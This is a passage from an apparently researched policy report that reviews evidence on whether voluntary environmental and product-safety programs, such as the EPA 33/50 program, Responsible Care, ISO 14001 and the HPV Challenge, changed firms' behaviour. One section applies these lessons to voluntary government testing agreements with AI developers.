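The 1988 baseline was also a problem because the program did not start until 1991. Releases of the 17 chemicals had already fallen by 16% by 1990, according to the analysis in Resources. Data compiled by Bi and Khanna (2008) in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* show a total fall of about 58% from 1988 to 1995, so more than a quarter of the fall came before the EPA had invited any firms to join. Vidovic and Khanna note that the firms that later joined had cut their releases more than the others during those early years.

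Arora and Cason addressed this by comparing releases of the program's chemicals with releases of other chemicals in the inventory, rather than members with non-members, so it matters less which firms joined. From 1988 to 1990, releases of the program's chemicals fell more slowly than releases of the others (16% against 24%), but from 1990 to 1991 they fell much faster (21% against 8%).

Other rules for the same chemicals changed at about the same time. An international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, was phasing out two of the 17 because they damage the ozone layer. In 1990 Congress classified all 17 as hazardous air pollutants, which firms could expect the EPA to regulate later. Bi and Khanna point out that some firms might have made early cuts for that reason alone. Non-members also sped up their reductions after 1990. Arora and Cason saw this as a spillover from the program, as cleaner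 substitutes became available, but the approaching regulation explains it at least as well.

### From a favorable estimate to a disputed one

The first estimate to correct for selection was encouraging. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied US chemical firms and found that participation led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases over 1991–93. Participation also lowered members' current return on investment, which suggests that at least some of them were spending money and not just claiming credit for past reductions.

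The usual correction has two steps. Researchers first estimate how likely each firm was to join, based on characteristics such as its size, emissions and inspection history. They then account for that probability when they estimate the effect of joining on emissions. To do this well, they need a factor that affected whether a firm joined but had no other connection with its later emissions. The 33/50 studies mostly used the timing of the EPA's invitations, since firms invited early were more likely to join. But the EPA invited the largest polluters first, so the timing was not random.

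A 2007 paper by Vidovic and Khanna examined more industries over 1991–95 and did not support the favorable result. As Bi and Khanna summarize it, the effect vanished after the researchers allowed for reductions that firms had made before the program and for changes over time that affected all firms. Members were already improving faster before they joined, and apparently they just continued to do so.

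*Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?* (Gamper-Rabindran, 2006) compared emissions before and after the program at individual plants instead of companies. It left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals, which were being phased out anyway. According to Bi and Khanna, the effect depended on the industry and on whether the chemicals went into air, water or land, with significant reductions in some cases and none in others.

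That study had no record of which plants had joined, so it counted every plant of a participating company as a member, which greatly overstated membership. In Bi and Khanna's data, only 1,033 of the more than 5,800 plants owned by participating companies had joined.

Vidovic and Khanna obtained the missing records for their 2011 paper. They compared 126 plants that had made their own commitment with 1,908 that had not, all owned by 197 listed companies that had joined the program. Since every plant belonged to a participating company, the good publicity of membership could not explain a difference between the two groups. They used each plant's predicted probability of joining to correct for selection, and allowed for its past emissions because plants change slowly. They found no statistically significant effect of joining.

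Their uncorrected figures show how easily the choice of sample can change the picture:

| Reduction in releases, 1991–95 | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| Listed companies in the sample (197 and 171) | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| All companies in the EPA's data (1,287 and 6,143) | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| Plants in the sample (126 and 1,908) | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| Plants of all participating companies (1,060 and 5,751) | 52.3% | 39.5% |

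Members did slightly worse than non-members among listed companies, but much better among all companies. Vidovic and Khanna acknowledge that their main sample may not be representative. A company that had pledged to cut its emissions could also have done so at plants that had not signed up, which would hide part of the program's effect. With only 126 participating plants, a modest effect could also go undetected.

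Bi and Khanna used a much larger sample of 12,463 plants, 860 of them participants, and reached the opposite conclusion. They estimated that participating plants reduced their releases 35% faster each year than the others. When they counted every plant of a participating company as a member, the figure fell to about 6%. Their conclusion did not change when they controlled for earlier reductions. Plants that joined in 1991 made significantly larger cuts than non-members, but later joiners did not.

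The 35% figure is hard to believe because, over four years, it would leave a participating plant with at most about a quarter of the emissions it would otherwise have had. In the last row of the table above, participants' emissions ended up only about a fifth lower than if they had fallen at the non-participants' rate. These totals give more weight to large plants than a regression does, which may explain some of the discrepancy, but probably not all of it. The published version, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, still found that participants cut emissions significantly faster, and that company-level data made the effect look smaller.

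According to Bi and Khanna, Innes and Sam also judged the program favorably, finding significant reductions both during it and in the three years after it ended. The program may well have sped up reductions at some plants that joined early. But the EPA's headline figure greatly overstates the program's effect, because much of the reduction would have happened anyway.

### ISO 14001, an audited standard

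ISO 14001 differs from the 33/50 program in almost every respect. The International Organization for Standardization, a private body, launched it in 1996. The standard requires a certified plant to review its environmental practices, assign responsibility for them and have a plan to correct problems, but it sets no limit on emissions. A firm can declare its own compliance, though the organization strongly encourages outside audits.

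In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied whether certified plants obeyed the law more often. They measured how much time about 3,700 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act spent out of compliance. To address selection, they controlled for each facility's earlier compliance record and tried to account for possible mutual influence between compliance and the decision to certify. They concluded that certified facilities had better compliance records than they would have had without joining.

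This program might work better than 33/50 partly because setting up the system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility, which should put off firms that want only a label. Potoski and Prakash also suggest that audits discourage deliberate violations and that the management system catches accidental ones, though they say they have no direct evidence of why certification helps.

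They also list reasons for skepticism. Any firm can join, even one with a poor compliance record, and multinational companies had a large part in writing the standard.

Selection is still a concern. Controlling for a plant's past record works well if the plant has always been careful, but less well if a new manager has just cleaned up the operation and applied for certification, because the plant would have improved without certification. The equipment on order in the ten-plant example poses the same problem.

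Time in violation is also a limited measure of success, because a plant can reduce it without emitting less. If regulators trust certified plants and inspect them less thoroughly, they will find fewer violations there even if nothing has changed. One Wisconsin official told Potoski and Prakash that very few regulators would give certified facilities an automatic pass, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out milder favoritism.

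A more convincing test would use firms that did not choose for themselves whether to join. In 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that they would require their direct suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certification. Nash suggests treating such customer demands as a natural experiment, since a supplier that joins to keep a contract was not necessarily cleaner beforehand. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* similarly uses the different dates on which federal and state governments introduced pollution-prevention programs, since an individual plant has little say in when its state starts one.

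### Comparing AI developers that submit models with those that do not

Statistical corrections of this kind can't be made for AI testing, because there are only six major US developers and only Meta has no announced agreement with CAISI. Meta's models might turn out to be the least safe of the six on some measure, but the company without an agreement would have a one in six chance of coming last even if the agreements made no difference. Even a large gap between Meta and the others could have existed before anyone signed.

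CAISI's testing agreements could plausibly attract both good and poor performers. A developer that already tests its models thoroughly for dangerous capabilities gives up little by letting CAISI do the same. A developer that has had a recent scandal, or badly wants government contracts, has more to gain from being seen to cooperate. Lenox and Nash thought that a procedure for expelling members might keep poor performers out, but CAISI has announced none.

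The dates of the agreements are less useful as evidence than they look. For about 20 months, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements while the other three signers did not. But the companies and the government chose those dates, and every developer's models and safeguards changed greatly during that time.

The 33/50 studies suggest asking when a developer decided on each safeguard. If it had planned a new filter for biology questions before CAISI saw the model, counting the filter as a result of testing would repeat the mistake of the 1988 baseline, which credited the 33/50 program with pollution cuts made before it began.

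Counting whole companies as participants is also risky, as it was when researchers treated every plant of a participating company as a member. A developer that submits one model out of five would count as a participant. Comparing the models developers submit with those they don't would be more informative, but outsiders would need to know which were which. Developers would still probably submit the models that worried them most, so tested models could look more dangerous than untested ones even if testing did no harm.

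Researchers studying 33/50 also had a legally required record of emissions from both members and non-members. No public record of AI models' dangerous capabilities covers participants and non-participants in the same way. Evaluators could fill part of the gap by running the same tests on every developer's models after release, when access no longer requires an agreement. They would have to test the models with the safeguards customers encounter, since a developer that stayed out would not supply a version without them.

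With so few companies, individual cases may be the best evidence. An analyst could look for a dated finding by a government evaluator, a change the developer made because of it, and signs that the developer's own tests had missed the problem. One well-documented case wouldn't show the average effect of testing, but it would be better evidence that testing can work than any comparison between five signers and one holdout.

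## Do members of voluntary programs do what they promise?

A firm can join a voluntary program, file its reports on time and run its plants as before. This is called symbolic compliance, and outsiders have trouble spotting it because the firm has often broken no rule. Many programs ask members for a plan or a procedure, which a firm can provide without reducing its pollution.

Researchers have looked most closely at whether members keep their promises in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program. Its American members had no compulsory outside checks for about 15 years, after which they had to accept them. Throughout that time, the Toxics Release Inventory covered both members' and non-members' plants.

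### Codes without an inspector

*Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) traces the chemical industry program of that name to a one-page statement of good intentions that the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote in 1979. Several members balked at signing, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might hold them to it after an accident. The association made signing a condition of membership in 1984, the year of the Bhopal disaster, and then developed detailed codes.

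The American program began in October 1989. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe its six codes, which contain more than 100 management practices. The codes cover pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, what happens to products after sale, and relations with neighbors.

The codes specified what firms had to set up without specifying how much they had to achieve. The pollution code, for instance, called for an ongoing reduction in waste but gave no figure. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet it by designing a cleaner production process or by using less office paper.

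Each member company graded its own progress once a year on a form signed by its chief executive. A board member of the trade association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's stated policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one.

From 1996, companies could volunteer for a peer review. But the reviewers looked only at management systems and did not check emissions or identify legal violations, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*.

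### Members' pollution and members' accidents

King and Lenox (2000) followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but most members were large and together they owned about a third of the plants.

Comparing tons of pollution would have been unfair to big plants and to plants that make inherently dirty products. King and Lenox therefore worked out how dirty each plant was for its size and type:

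1. They added up its releases of 246 chemicals and gave the more toxic ones more weight. The weights came from the size of spill that a firm must report by law, so one pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a chemical with a 5,000-pound limit.
2. For every year and every narrow branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally release.
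3. They took the gap between actual and expected releases as the plant's relative emissions. A firm's score was the average for its plants, with bigger plants counting for more.

From 1990 to 1996, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This was true of both firms and individual plants.

King and Lenox then repeated the analysis, controlling for all lasting differences between firms, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. But this test is weak because it relies only on companies that joined or left during those years, and few did. King and Lenox describe the case for slower improvement as "weakly supported". They are more confident that membership did not speed up improvement.

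An early version of a later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticizes both tests. The first did not correct for which firms chose to join, and both used unreliable data about plants' output. A plant whose production fell by 20% was supposed to report a ratio of 0.8, but might write 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with selection by looking at each company's other plants. Suppose Dow comes under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. That pressure may lead the whole company to join Responsible Care, but it gives Dow no direct reason to clean up a plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant then improves faster than similar plants outside the program, membership is a likely cause.

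The data covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Before the correction for which firms joined, membership was associated with roughly 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. After it, the difference was only 3% to 5% and not statistically significant, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Most of the original gap therefore came from which firms had joined.

The finished study, published in 2013, had a larger sample of 3,278 plants and a much worse result for the program. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so an increase of that size would cancel nearly four years of progress. Membership also raised pollution intensity by 15.1%, which is outside the range in the earlier version. The estimates changed too much between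 versions to be a good guide to the size of the effect, but neither version supports the idea that members cleaned up faster.

King and Lenox suggest that joining an environmental program could make a plant dirtier because membership makes companies look alike. Activists and regulators would then put less pressure on the worst polluters, which could do less to limit their pollution.

Members do seem to have kept one of their promises. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated that membership prevented a much smaller number, 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

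The same two economists, studying the same program over the same period, found more pollution and fewer accidents. A plausible reason is that an explosion damages the owner's property and makes the news, while routine emissions do neither. If so, companies worked hardest on the part of the program that already served their own interests.

### Responsible Care after certification

By 2002 the program required little beyond what the law already did. Government rules covered 75% of its original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to Vidovic and colleagues. In 2002 the trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that every member would have to get certified by independent auditors. The system started in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. They must renew the certificate every three years.

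This change allowed a before-and-after test. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants. They found no statistically discernible effect of certification. In the 2013 draft of the study, members' plants emitted more than the others throughout. Emissions were falling in both groups, and members' emissions fell no faster after the audits began.

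*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants. Certification had no significant effect on how likely or severe accidents were.

These results are disappointing for anyone who expects audits to fix a weak program, but they may understate the effect of audits. Members knew in 2002 that audits were coming, and any that improved early would have made the change after 2005 look smaller. Serious accidents are also rare enough that a modest improvement could go undetected.

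The simplest explanation is probably that auditors check only whether a company has a system for setting environmental goals and working toward them. The standard sets no limit on emissions, so a plant could pass and still be among the dirtiest of its kind.

Andrew King, writing for the Tuck School of Business, gives a more favorable account. He says the industry responded constructively to the 2000 study by changing the program's leadership, bringing in outside verification and designing a system for disciplining noncompliant members. He also cites his 2005 research with Lenox and Ann Terlaak, which found that members were more likely to have management systems that were reducing toxic waste. But that paper came out in the year certification began, so it provides little evidence of whether certification worked.

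### Early and late joiners in the Climate Challenge

A program's average results can hide differences between members who take it seriously and members who don't. In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009) found this split in the Climate Challenge, a US program for electric utilities that ran from 1995 to 2000.

The power industry helped to create the program while the Clinton administration was considering limits on greenhouse gases. The Department of Energy said openly that a successful voluntary effort might make legislation unnecessary. Each utility chose its own target for 2000 and reported its own progress. It faced no penalty for missing the target and could leave at any time.

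Delmas and Montes-Sancho divided 132 large utilities into three groups:

| Group | Utilities | Political pressure | Earlier spending on air pollution controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed at the opening ceremony in March 1995 | 62 | Highest | Highest |
| Signed later | 21 | About the same as for those that never joined | Lowest |
| Never joined | 49 | Low | In between |

A utility counted as under political pressure if it operated in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, or if it spent a lot on dealings with regulators. The early joiners had also helped negotiate the program's rules. They were more likely to belong to the industry's trade association and to be among the biggest sellers of electricity in their states.

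Delmas and Montes-Sancho found that participants as a whole did not cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity significantly more than outsiders did. The estimated relative reduction was only 1.6%. Early joiners did significantly better than outsiders, with a relative reduction of 14.1%. The estimate for late joiners pointed to higher emissions, but it was so uncertain that it could easily be due to chance.

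The average result alone suggests that the program did nothing for anybody, and that might still be right. Delmas and Montes-Sancho predicted which utilities would join early partly from the politics of their home states, then used those predictions to explain emissions. But a utility in a state with strict politicians may well cut its emissions without any program. The early joiners' better record is therefore evidence that they did more than sign, but weaker evidence that signing made them do it.

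### Ski resorts

The American ski industry launched its Sustainable Slopes program in 2000. High Country News' *Ski areas green image not backed by action* summarizes a 2004 study of the program by two policy scholars, Jorge Rivera and Peter de Leon. The program had 177 member resorts, no outside oversight, no specific performance standards and no sanctions. Members were more likely than other resorts to get poor marks on a scorecard compiled by conservation groups.

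Rivera and de Leon thought that ski resorts were joining the program to improve their green reputation without doing the work. According to Grist's *New Report Blasts Ski Industry’s Voluntary Environmental Program*, they also blamed the US Forest Service and the EPA for backing the program, since official support gave it credibility it had not earned. A 2006 follow-up study by Rivera, de Leon and Koerber also found no link between membership and better performance, as Vidovic and colleagues report.

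The scorecard result could also mean that the worst resorts joined in order to improve. The follow-up is better evidence of whether members kept their promises, because by then they had had several years to improve.

Some people in the industry replied that it was unfair to expect a trade association to enforce a voluntary charter, and that the responsibility lay with each resort (SAM Magazine's *Clearing the Air on Sustainable Slopes*). That is a reasonable account of what trade associations can do, but it is also a good reason not to treat membership as evidence that a resort keeps its promises. The program still continues, and the trade association's own page, NSAA's *Sustainable Slopes*, lists more than 200 participating ski areas.

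### Why the label can be cheap

A bit of arithmetic shows why a member might do nothing. Suppose that keeping the program's promises costs a firm *C*, while signing up and filing reports costs only *s*. If the firm does nothing else, outsiders will find out with probability *d*, and the exposure will cost it *L*. Doing the real work pays only if

*C − s ≤ d × L*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that doing the promised work would cost a firm 10, doing only the paperwork would cost it 1, and being exposed for doing only the paperwork would cost it another 12. The firm will do the work only if the chance of exposure is at least 75%. When the public can see who belongs to a program but not what members do, that chance is close to zero, and the firm will do only the paperwork. The public is in much the same position with the AI testing agreements.

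Firms differ in their costs and in how closely they are watched. A utility that has already bought most of the equipment might face a cost of 4 instead of 10, and a 25% chance of exposure would then be enough. The early joiners in the Climate Challenge fit this description fairly well, since they had spent more on pollution controls and, as big local companies, could expect people to check up on them.

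A firm that joins late also benefits from the reputation that earlier members have given the program. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that participants in the Climate Challenge had already committed to cuts equal to almost half of what the United States had pledged internationally in 1992. A utility that joined after that could reasonably expect the program to look successful with or without its help.

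Staying out had become embarrassing. Nine months after the program's opening ceremony, a nonprofit, the Council on Economic Priorities, put the utility Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. Other utilities could see that joining would remove one reason for criticism, whatever they then did at their power stations.

Members that keep their promises have little reason to expose those that don't. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that early joiners tolerated idle members because the agreement needed enough members to survive. If the companies under the most political pressure had left in protest, they would have drawn attention to themselves and perhaps brought on the regulation they had joined to avoid.

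### Did outsiders learn from members?

All these comparisons could understate a program's effect, because non-members may pick up useful know-how that the program develops. Both groups would then improve, and members would look no better than non-members even though the program worked. Brau and Carraro cite work by Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell, who argue that many of the EPA's voluntary programs exist mainly to spread cheap ways of cutting emissions.

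Responsible Care could have done this through its codes, which told members to check the environmental performance of their suppliers and customers and train them where necessary. King and Lenox's findings fit this explanation. The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years they studied. After the program began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with only about 2 points for members.

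Know-how that passed from members to non-members should presumably have helped the members too, but the members were improving hardly any faster than before. They might have known it all already, but in that case they learned nothing from the program. King and Lenox suggest that the program may also have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it. The change came just as Congress tightened the law on hazardous air pollutants and the EPA launched its 33/50 program, both of which also reached non-members.

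The Climate Challenge results are harder to explain by spillovers of know-how. If know-how had spread freely, the late joiners should have picked it up too, and the early joiners would have differed little from the rest. Spillovers could still have reduced the early joiners' lead.

An analyst could test for spillovers directly by comparing non-members that trade with members to those that don't. If know-how was spreading, the first group should have improved faster. None of these studies made that comparison, so spillovers remain a real possibility with little evidence to support them.

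### Publication, audits and expulsion

A member's incentive to do the work it promised depends on the chance that it will be exposed for not doing it, multiplied by the harm exposure would cause it. An outside audit raises the chance of exposure, and a threat of expulsion can raise the harm. But an audit gives members no added reason to comply if the program never acts on the results, and neither does a threat of expulsion if the program never looks for cheats.

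Publishing results should also help, because it lets outsiders check on members. The Canadian version of Responsible Care began requiring members to report their emissions in 1993 and added external verification in 1994. It also asked one company to leave for neglecting its duty to consult the public. Members' total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, fell by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. But Moffet and colleagues acknowledge that part of the fall came from laws and other government programs. The association also represented nearly the whole industry, which left few non-members for comparison.

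American experience suggests that publishing data does little by itself. Anyone could look up a Responsible Care member's plants in the Toxics Release Inventory, but few people would have done the kind of calculations King and Lenox did to tell whether a plant was dirty for its size and type. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", meaning people who are independent enough to be fair and have enough data to judge a particular firm.

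The best evidence for audits comes from ISO 14001. According to Vidovic and colleagues, the two most systematic studies, one by Potoski and Prakash and one by Michael Toffel, found that certified plants cut their emissions more than others. Another study found no link between certification and lower emissions. Several earlier studies were more favorable, but they relied on surveys in which managers judged how well certification had worked, probably after choosing it themselves.

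Responsible Care modeled its certification on ISO 14001, but Responsible Care's audits made no visible difference. One likely reason is selection, since plants that apply for ISO 14001 probably expect to do well, whereas Responsible Care's members had to accept audits or leave their trade association.

There is even less evidence on expulsion. It comes mainly from Lenox and Nash's comparison of four trade associations, which examined who joined rather than how members behaved afterwards. Across the programs in this section, members without outside checks or penalties generally cut their pollution no faster than non-members. That finding is fairly solid because it has appeared in several industries. The evidence that adding an audit or a penalty would make such a program effective is much weaker.

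The most promising example was backed by a government agency. American nuclear power companies regulate themselves through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees considers the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies to monitor than the chemical industry, and regulation had left those companies with less reason to compete, so the threat of a shutdown may explain only part of the institute's success.

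## What happened when governments asked firms to submit test data voluntarily?

Most of the programs in the previous sections were meant to change how companies ran their plants. CAISI instead wants to examine AI developers' products before the public gets them. The closest precedents are programs in which a government agency asked companies for safety information about their products. American and British agencies have tried this with industrial chemicals, engineered nanomaterials, genetically engineered crops, food ingredients and cosmetics. Practically every crop developer took part, but about 90% of commercial nanomaterials in the United States went unreported.

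### Industrial chemicals

In 1998 the EPA looked for public safety data on the chemicals that American companies made or imported in the largest amounts. It found no data on any of six basic kinds of hazard for 43% of them. Only 7% had at least one result for each of the six.

The EPA could order companies to run tests, but the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 made this very hard. The agency first had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and substantial amounts reached people or the environment. It also had to show that existing data fell short and that testing was necessary. Denison (2007), in *High Hopes, Low Marks*, calls this a Catch-22, because the agency needed evidence about a chemical before it could demand any. In 30 years it had compelled tests on only about 200 chemicals.

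So the EPA asked for volunteers. In October 1998 it announced the High Production Volume Challenge jointly with two trade associations and the campaign group Environmental Defense, according to EPA's *Status Report on the High Production Volume (HPV) Challenge Program* (2001). The Challenge covered chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. A company that agreed to "sponsor" one of them took on the following work:

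1. It summarized the existing studies and published a plan for filling the gaps.
2. It waited up to 120 days while the EPA and the public commented on the plan.
3. It filled the gaps and submitted a final set of data by the end of 2004.

Companies could also go through a parallel international program under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which had no public comment period.

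The original list had 2,782 chemicals. The EPA dropped 425 of them, mostly because companies no longer made them in such large amounts, and OECD governments took on another 193. Companies sponsored 1,899 of the remaining 2,164, or 88%, even though the program had no penalties. The other 265 had no sponsor and became known as orphans.

Companies did much worse at delivering the data. By July 2007, two and a half years after the deadline, sponsors had completed their work on 959 chemicals, mostly by their own account. That was 51% of the chemicals they had promised to cover and 44% of those that needed a sponsor. For another 384, sponsors had not submitted even a first summary. The EPA had already publicly praised some of these companies for volunteering.

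EPA's *Voluntary Chemical Sponsorships* gives a more favorable official count of over 2,200 sponsored chemicals. That total probably includes 373 that were not on the original list, and it doesn't show whether firms submitted any data.

Denison was not a neutral judge, since he worked for Environmental Defense, which had helped design the Challenge, but he had as much reason to defend the program as to attack it. In June 2004, he called the program as a whole "incredibly successful" in Environmental Defense's *10% Of High-Volume Chemicals Still Need Company Sponsors*. Three years later, he gave the industry a D and the EPA a C-minus.

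### What the sponsors sent in

Sponsors proposed to run new tests for fewer than 10% of the data points. They planned to fill 50–60% with existing studies, many of them unpublished, and to estimate most of the rest using computer models or data on similar chemicals. The rules allowed this, and it saved money and spared laboratory animals. But of the submissions that the EPA or Environmental Defense reviewed, 83% needed or might need more testing, according to at least one of the two.

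The quality of submissions also fell over time. Environmental Defense graded every first submission it reviewed, and the average dropped from 3.4 out of 4 in 2001 to 1.8 in 2006. The most conscientious companies may have filed first, much as the utilities that joined the Climate Challenge early did better than those that joined late. Another possibility is that the last chemicals were harder to deal with. Many companies later revised their submissions, so the grades are a weaker guide to the final data. But when the EPA drafted its first five hazard assessments from supposedly final data, it found gaps in the data for at least two.

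The data still had some value. By December 2006 the EPA had run 755 chemicals through an automated screen and put 213 of them in the top group for further scrutiny. Before the Challenge, it could not have screened most of these chemicals without years of legal work.

### What the EPA did about the orphans

The EPA had said from the start that it would compel testing of any chemical without a sponsor. In December 2000 it proposed a test rule for 37 of these orphans. The final rule, issued in March 2006, covered only 17, and the agency then dropped one of those. The EPA may have had good reasons to drop some, such as a fall in production or a late sponsor. Even so, after nearly nine years it had compelled tests on only 6% of the orphans.

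In August 2006 the EPA tried an easier form of compulsion, ordering the makers of 243 orphan chemicals, later reduced to 208, to hand over unpublished safety studies and figures on production and exposure that they already had. It hoped this information would help justify more test rules. In 2011 it completed rules for a few dozen more chemicals. *No orphan left behind* (Denison and Tracy, 2012) describes two proposed rules for the last 45, including one that would require tests for 23 of them. The EPA was still working through the holdouts more than 13 years after it launched the Challenge. In 2016 Congress gave it the power to order tests without a full rulemaking.

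Although the threat of a test rule was weak, companies sponsored 88% of the chemicals, probably mainly because volunteering was cheap. A test rule would have required laboratory tests, while a sponsor could use old studies and estimates, so even a small chance of a rule could make volunteering worthwhile. The trade associations had also endorsed the program, and the EPA published which companies sponsored which chemicals.

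A later program supports this. After 1998, several hundred more chemicals passed the million-pound mark, and in 2005 the industry announced its own program for them, without the EPA as a partner. By July 2007, companies had sponsored only 231 of the 574 eligible chemicals, or 40%, and none of their data was public. The industry was asked for much the same information as before, but this time the government had made no comparable promise to pursue companies that did not take part. The newer chemicals may also have had smaller producers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

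### Nanomaterials in Britain and the United States

Engineered nanomaterials contain particles or structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometers across, small enough to behave differently from the same substance in bulk. In 2008, University of Edinburgh researchers showed that some carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like reactions in mice. Regulators had no evidence of harm to people, but they knew little about which companies were making which nanomaterials.

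Britain's environment department, Defra, opened a two-year voluntary reporting scheme in September 2006. It asked companies and researchers which nanomaterials they handled and what they knew about the properties and risks. After 20 months it had received nine submissions, seven from industry and two from academia, according to Bergeson (2008), in *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*. The final total was 13, the UK Government (2009) told the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which had recommended mandatory reporting. The government leaned toward a simpler voluntary scheme and said it would reconsider a mandatory one if companies ignored the simpler scheme too.

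The EPA's Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, which started in January 2008, failed despite wide publicity. Officials contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and spoke at over 30 meetings. In the basic part of the program, the EPA asked companies for information they already had. In the in-depth part, it invited them to help develop new test data.

By December 2008, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to the program's in-depth part. In its *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), EPA compared the reports with two public databases and estimated that about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market were missing. Nearly two-thirds of the chemicals those nanomaterials are based on were also missing. Both figures are rough because the databases mixed research materials with commercial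 ones and included foreign suppliers. Few of the reports contained toxicity studies, and the agency concluded that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test" their nanomaterials.

The same report judges the program a success so far, mainly because the EPA knew more than it had a year earlier. Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Both are partly right. A few good submissions can be useful, and British officials said the ones they received were enough to conclude that one material, cerium oxide, posed no threat to health or the environment. But a regulator that hears about only one product in ten can't tell whether the rest are worse.

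Volunteering could also get a company into trouble. The EPA lists among the program's benefits that it helped identify several companies that had failed to file legally required notices for their carbon nanotubes and fullerenes. A company lawyer who read that would have had good reason to advise against joining.

### How other countries fared

The OECD's *Information Gathering Schemes on Nanomaterials* (2011) compares nine national surveys and gives response ratings for eight. Five of the eight were rated low or very low, meaning that under 40% of companies replied. The surveys in Britain, the United States and Australia were all rated very low, with response rates below 20%.

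Two surveys got replies from more than 80% of recipients. One was a Czech survey that companies had to answer. The other was by Japan's economy ministry, and according to the Japanese response, it succeeded because officials held long discussions with industry while drafting it. The ministry's task was also easier because it asked about only six kinds of material and sent the survey to individual companies instead of publishing a general invitation.

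The Czech survey also shows that a legal duty has limits. Officials said that some of the information they received was incomplete or of low value, and that they might have missed companies not on their list.

The American response to the OECD recommended making submission mandatory, but the EPA did not propose a rule until April 2015 or finish it until January 2017. EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017) requires a one-time report on each material, covering its identity, production volume, uses, exposure and any existing safety studies. The agency estimated that this would cost industry about $28 million in the first year and $3 million a year after that. Companies did not have to resubmit information they had volunteered in 2008, but this benefit of joining was small and came very late.

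The rule requires companies to report what they know or can reasonably find out, but not to run tests. It therefore replaced the basic part of the old program but included no mandatory version of the in-depth part, which only four companies had joined.

### Genetically engineered crops

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a far better response from developers of genetically engineered crops. Under its 1992 policy, most food from these crops needs no approval before sale, and the developer is responsible for making sure it is safe. The FDA invites developers to consult it first. A company sends a summary of its safety and nutrition data, and FDA scientists ask questions. When they have no more questions, the agency tells the company so in a letter, which is not an approval.

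The FDA has said it believes that every developer intending to sell such a crop for food in the United States has gone through this process. No law requires it, but a developer would gain very little by skipping it:

- Grain traders and food manufacturers don't want a crop that the FDA hasn't looked at.
- Japan, the European Union and other export markets have compulsory reviews of their own, so the developer needs most of the data anyway.
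- If something went wrong, a company that had avoided the FDA would be in a terrible position in court.

In 2000, StarLink corn, which the EPA had allowed only in animal feed, turned up in taco shells. Food companies recalled hundreds of products, and some foreign buyers avoided American corn. The developer had not skipped an FDA consultation, but every seed company could see how much selling a crop without full clearance might cost.

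Although submitting data to the FDA is voluntary, the agency also has legal power to take unsafe food off the market and to require approval if a crop contains a new substance that counts as a food additive. A developer that ignored the FDA would still have to deal with other agencies, which have compulsory powers over field trials and over crops that make their own pesticide.

In January 2001 the FDA proposed requiring firms to notify it at least 120 days before a crop went on sale, but it never finalized the rule. Good participation in the voluntary system may have been part of the reason, much as early self-regulation weakens the case for a law in Fleckinger and Glachant's model.

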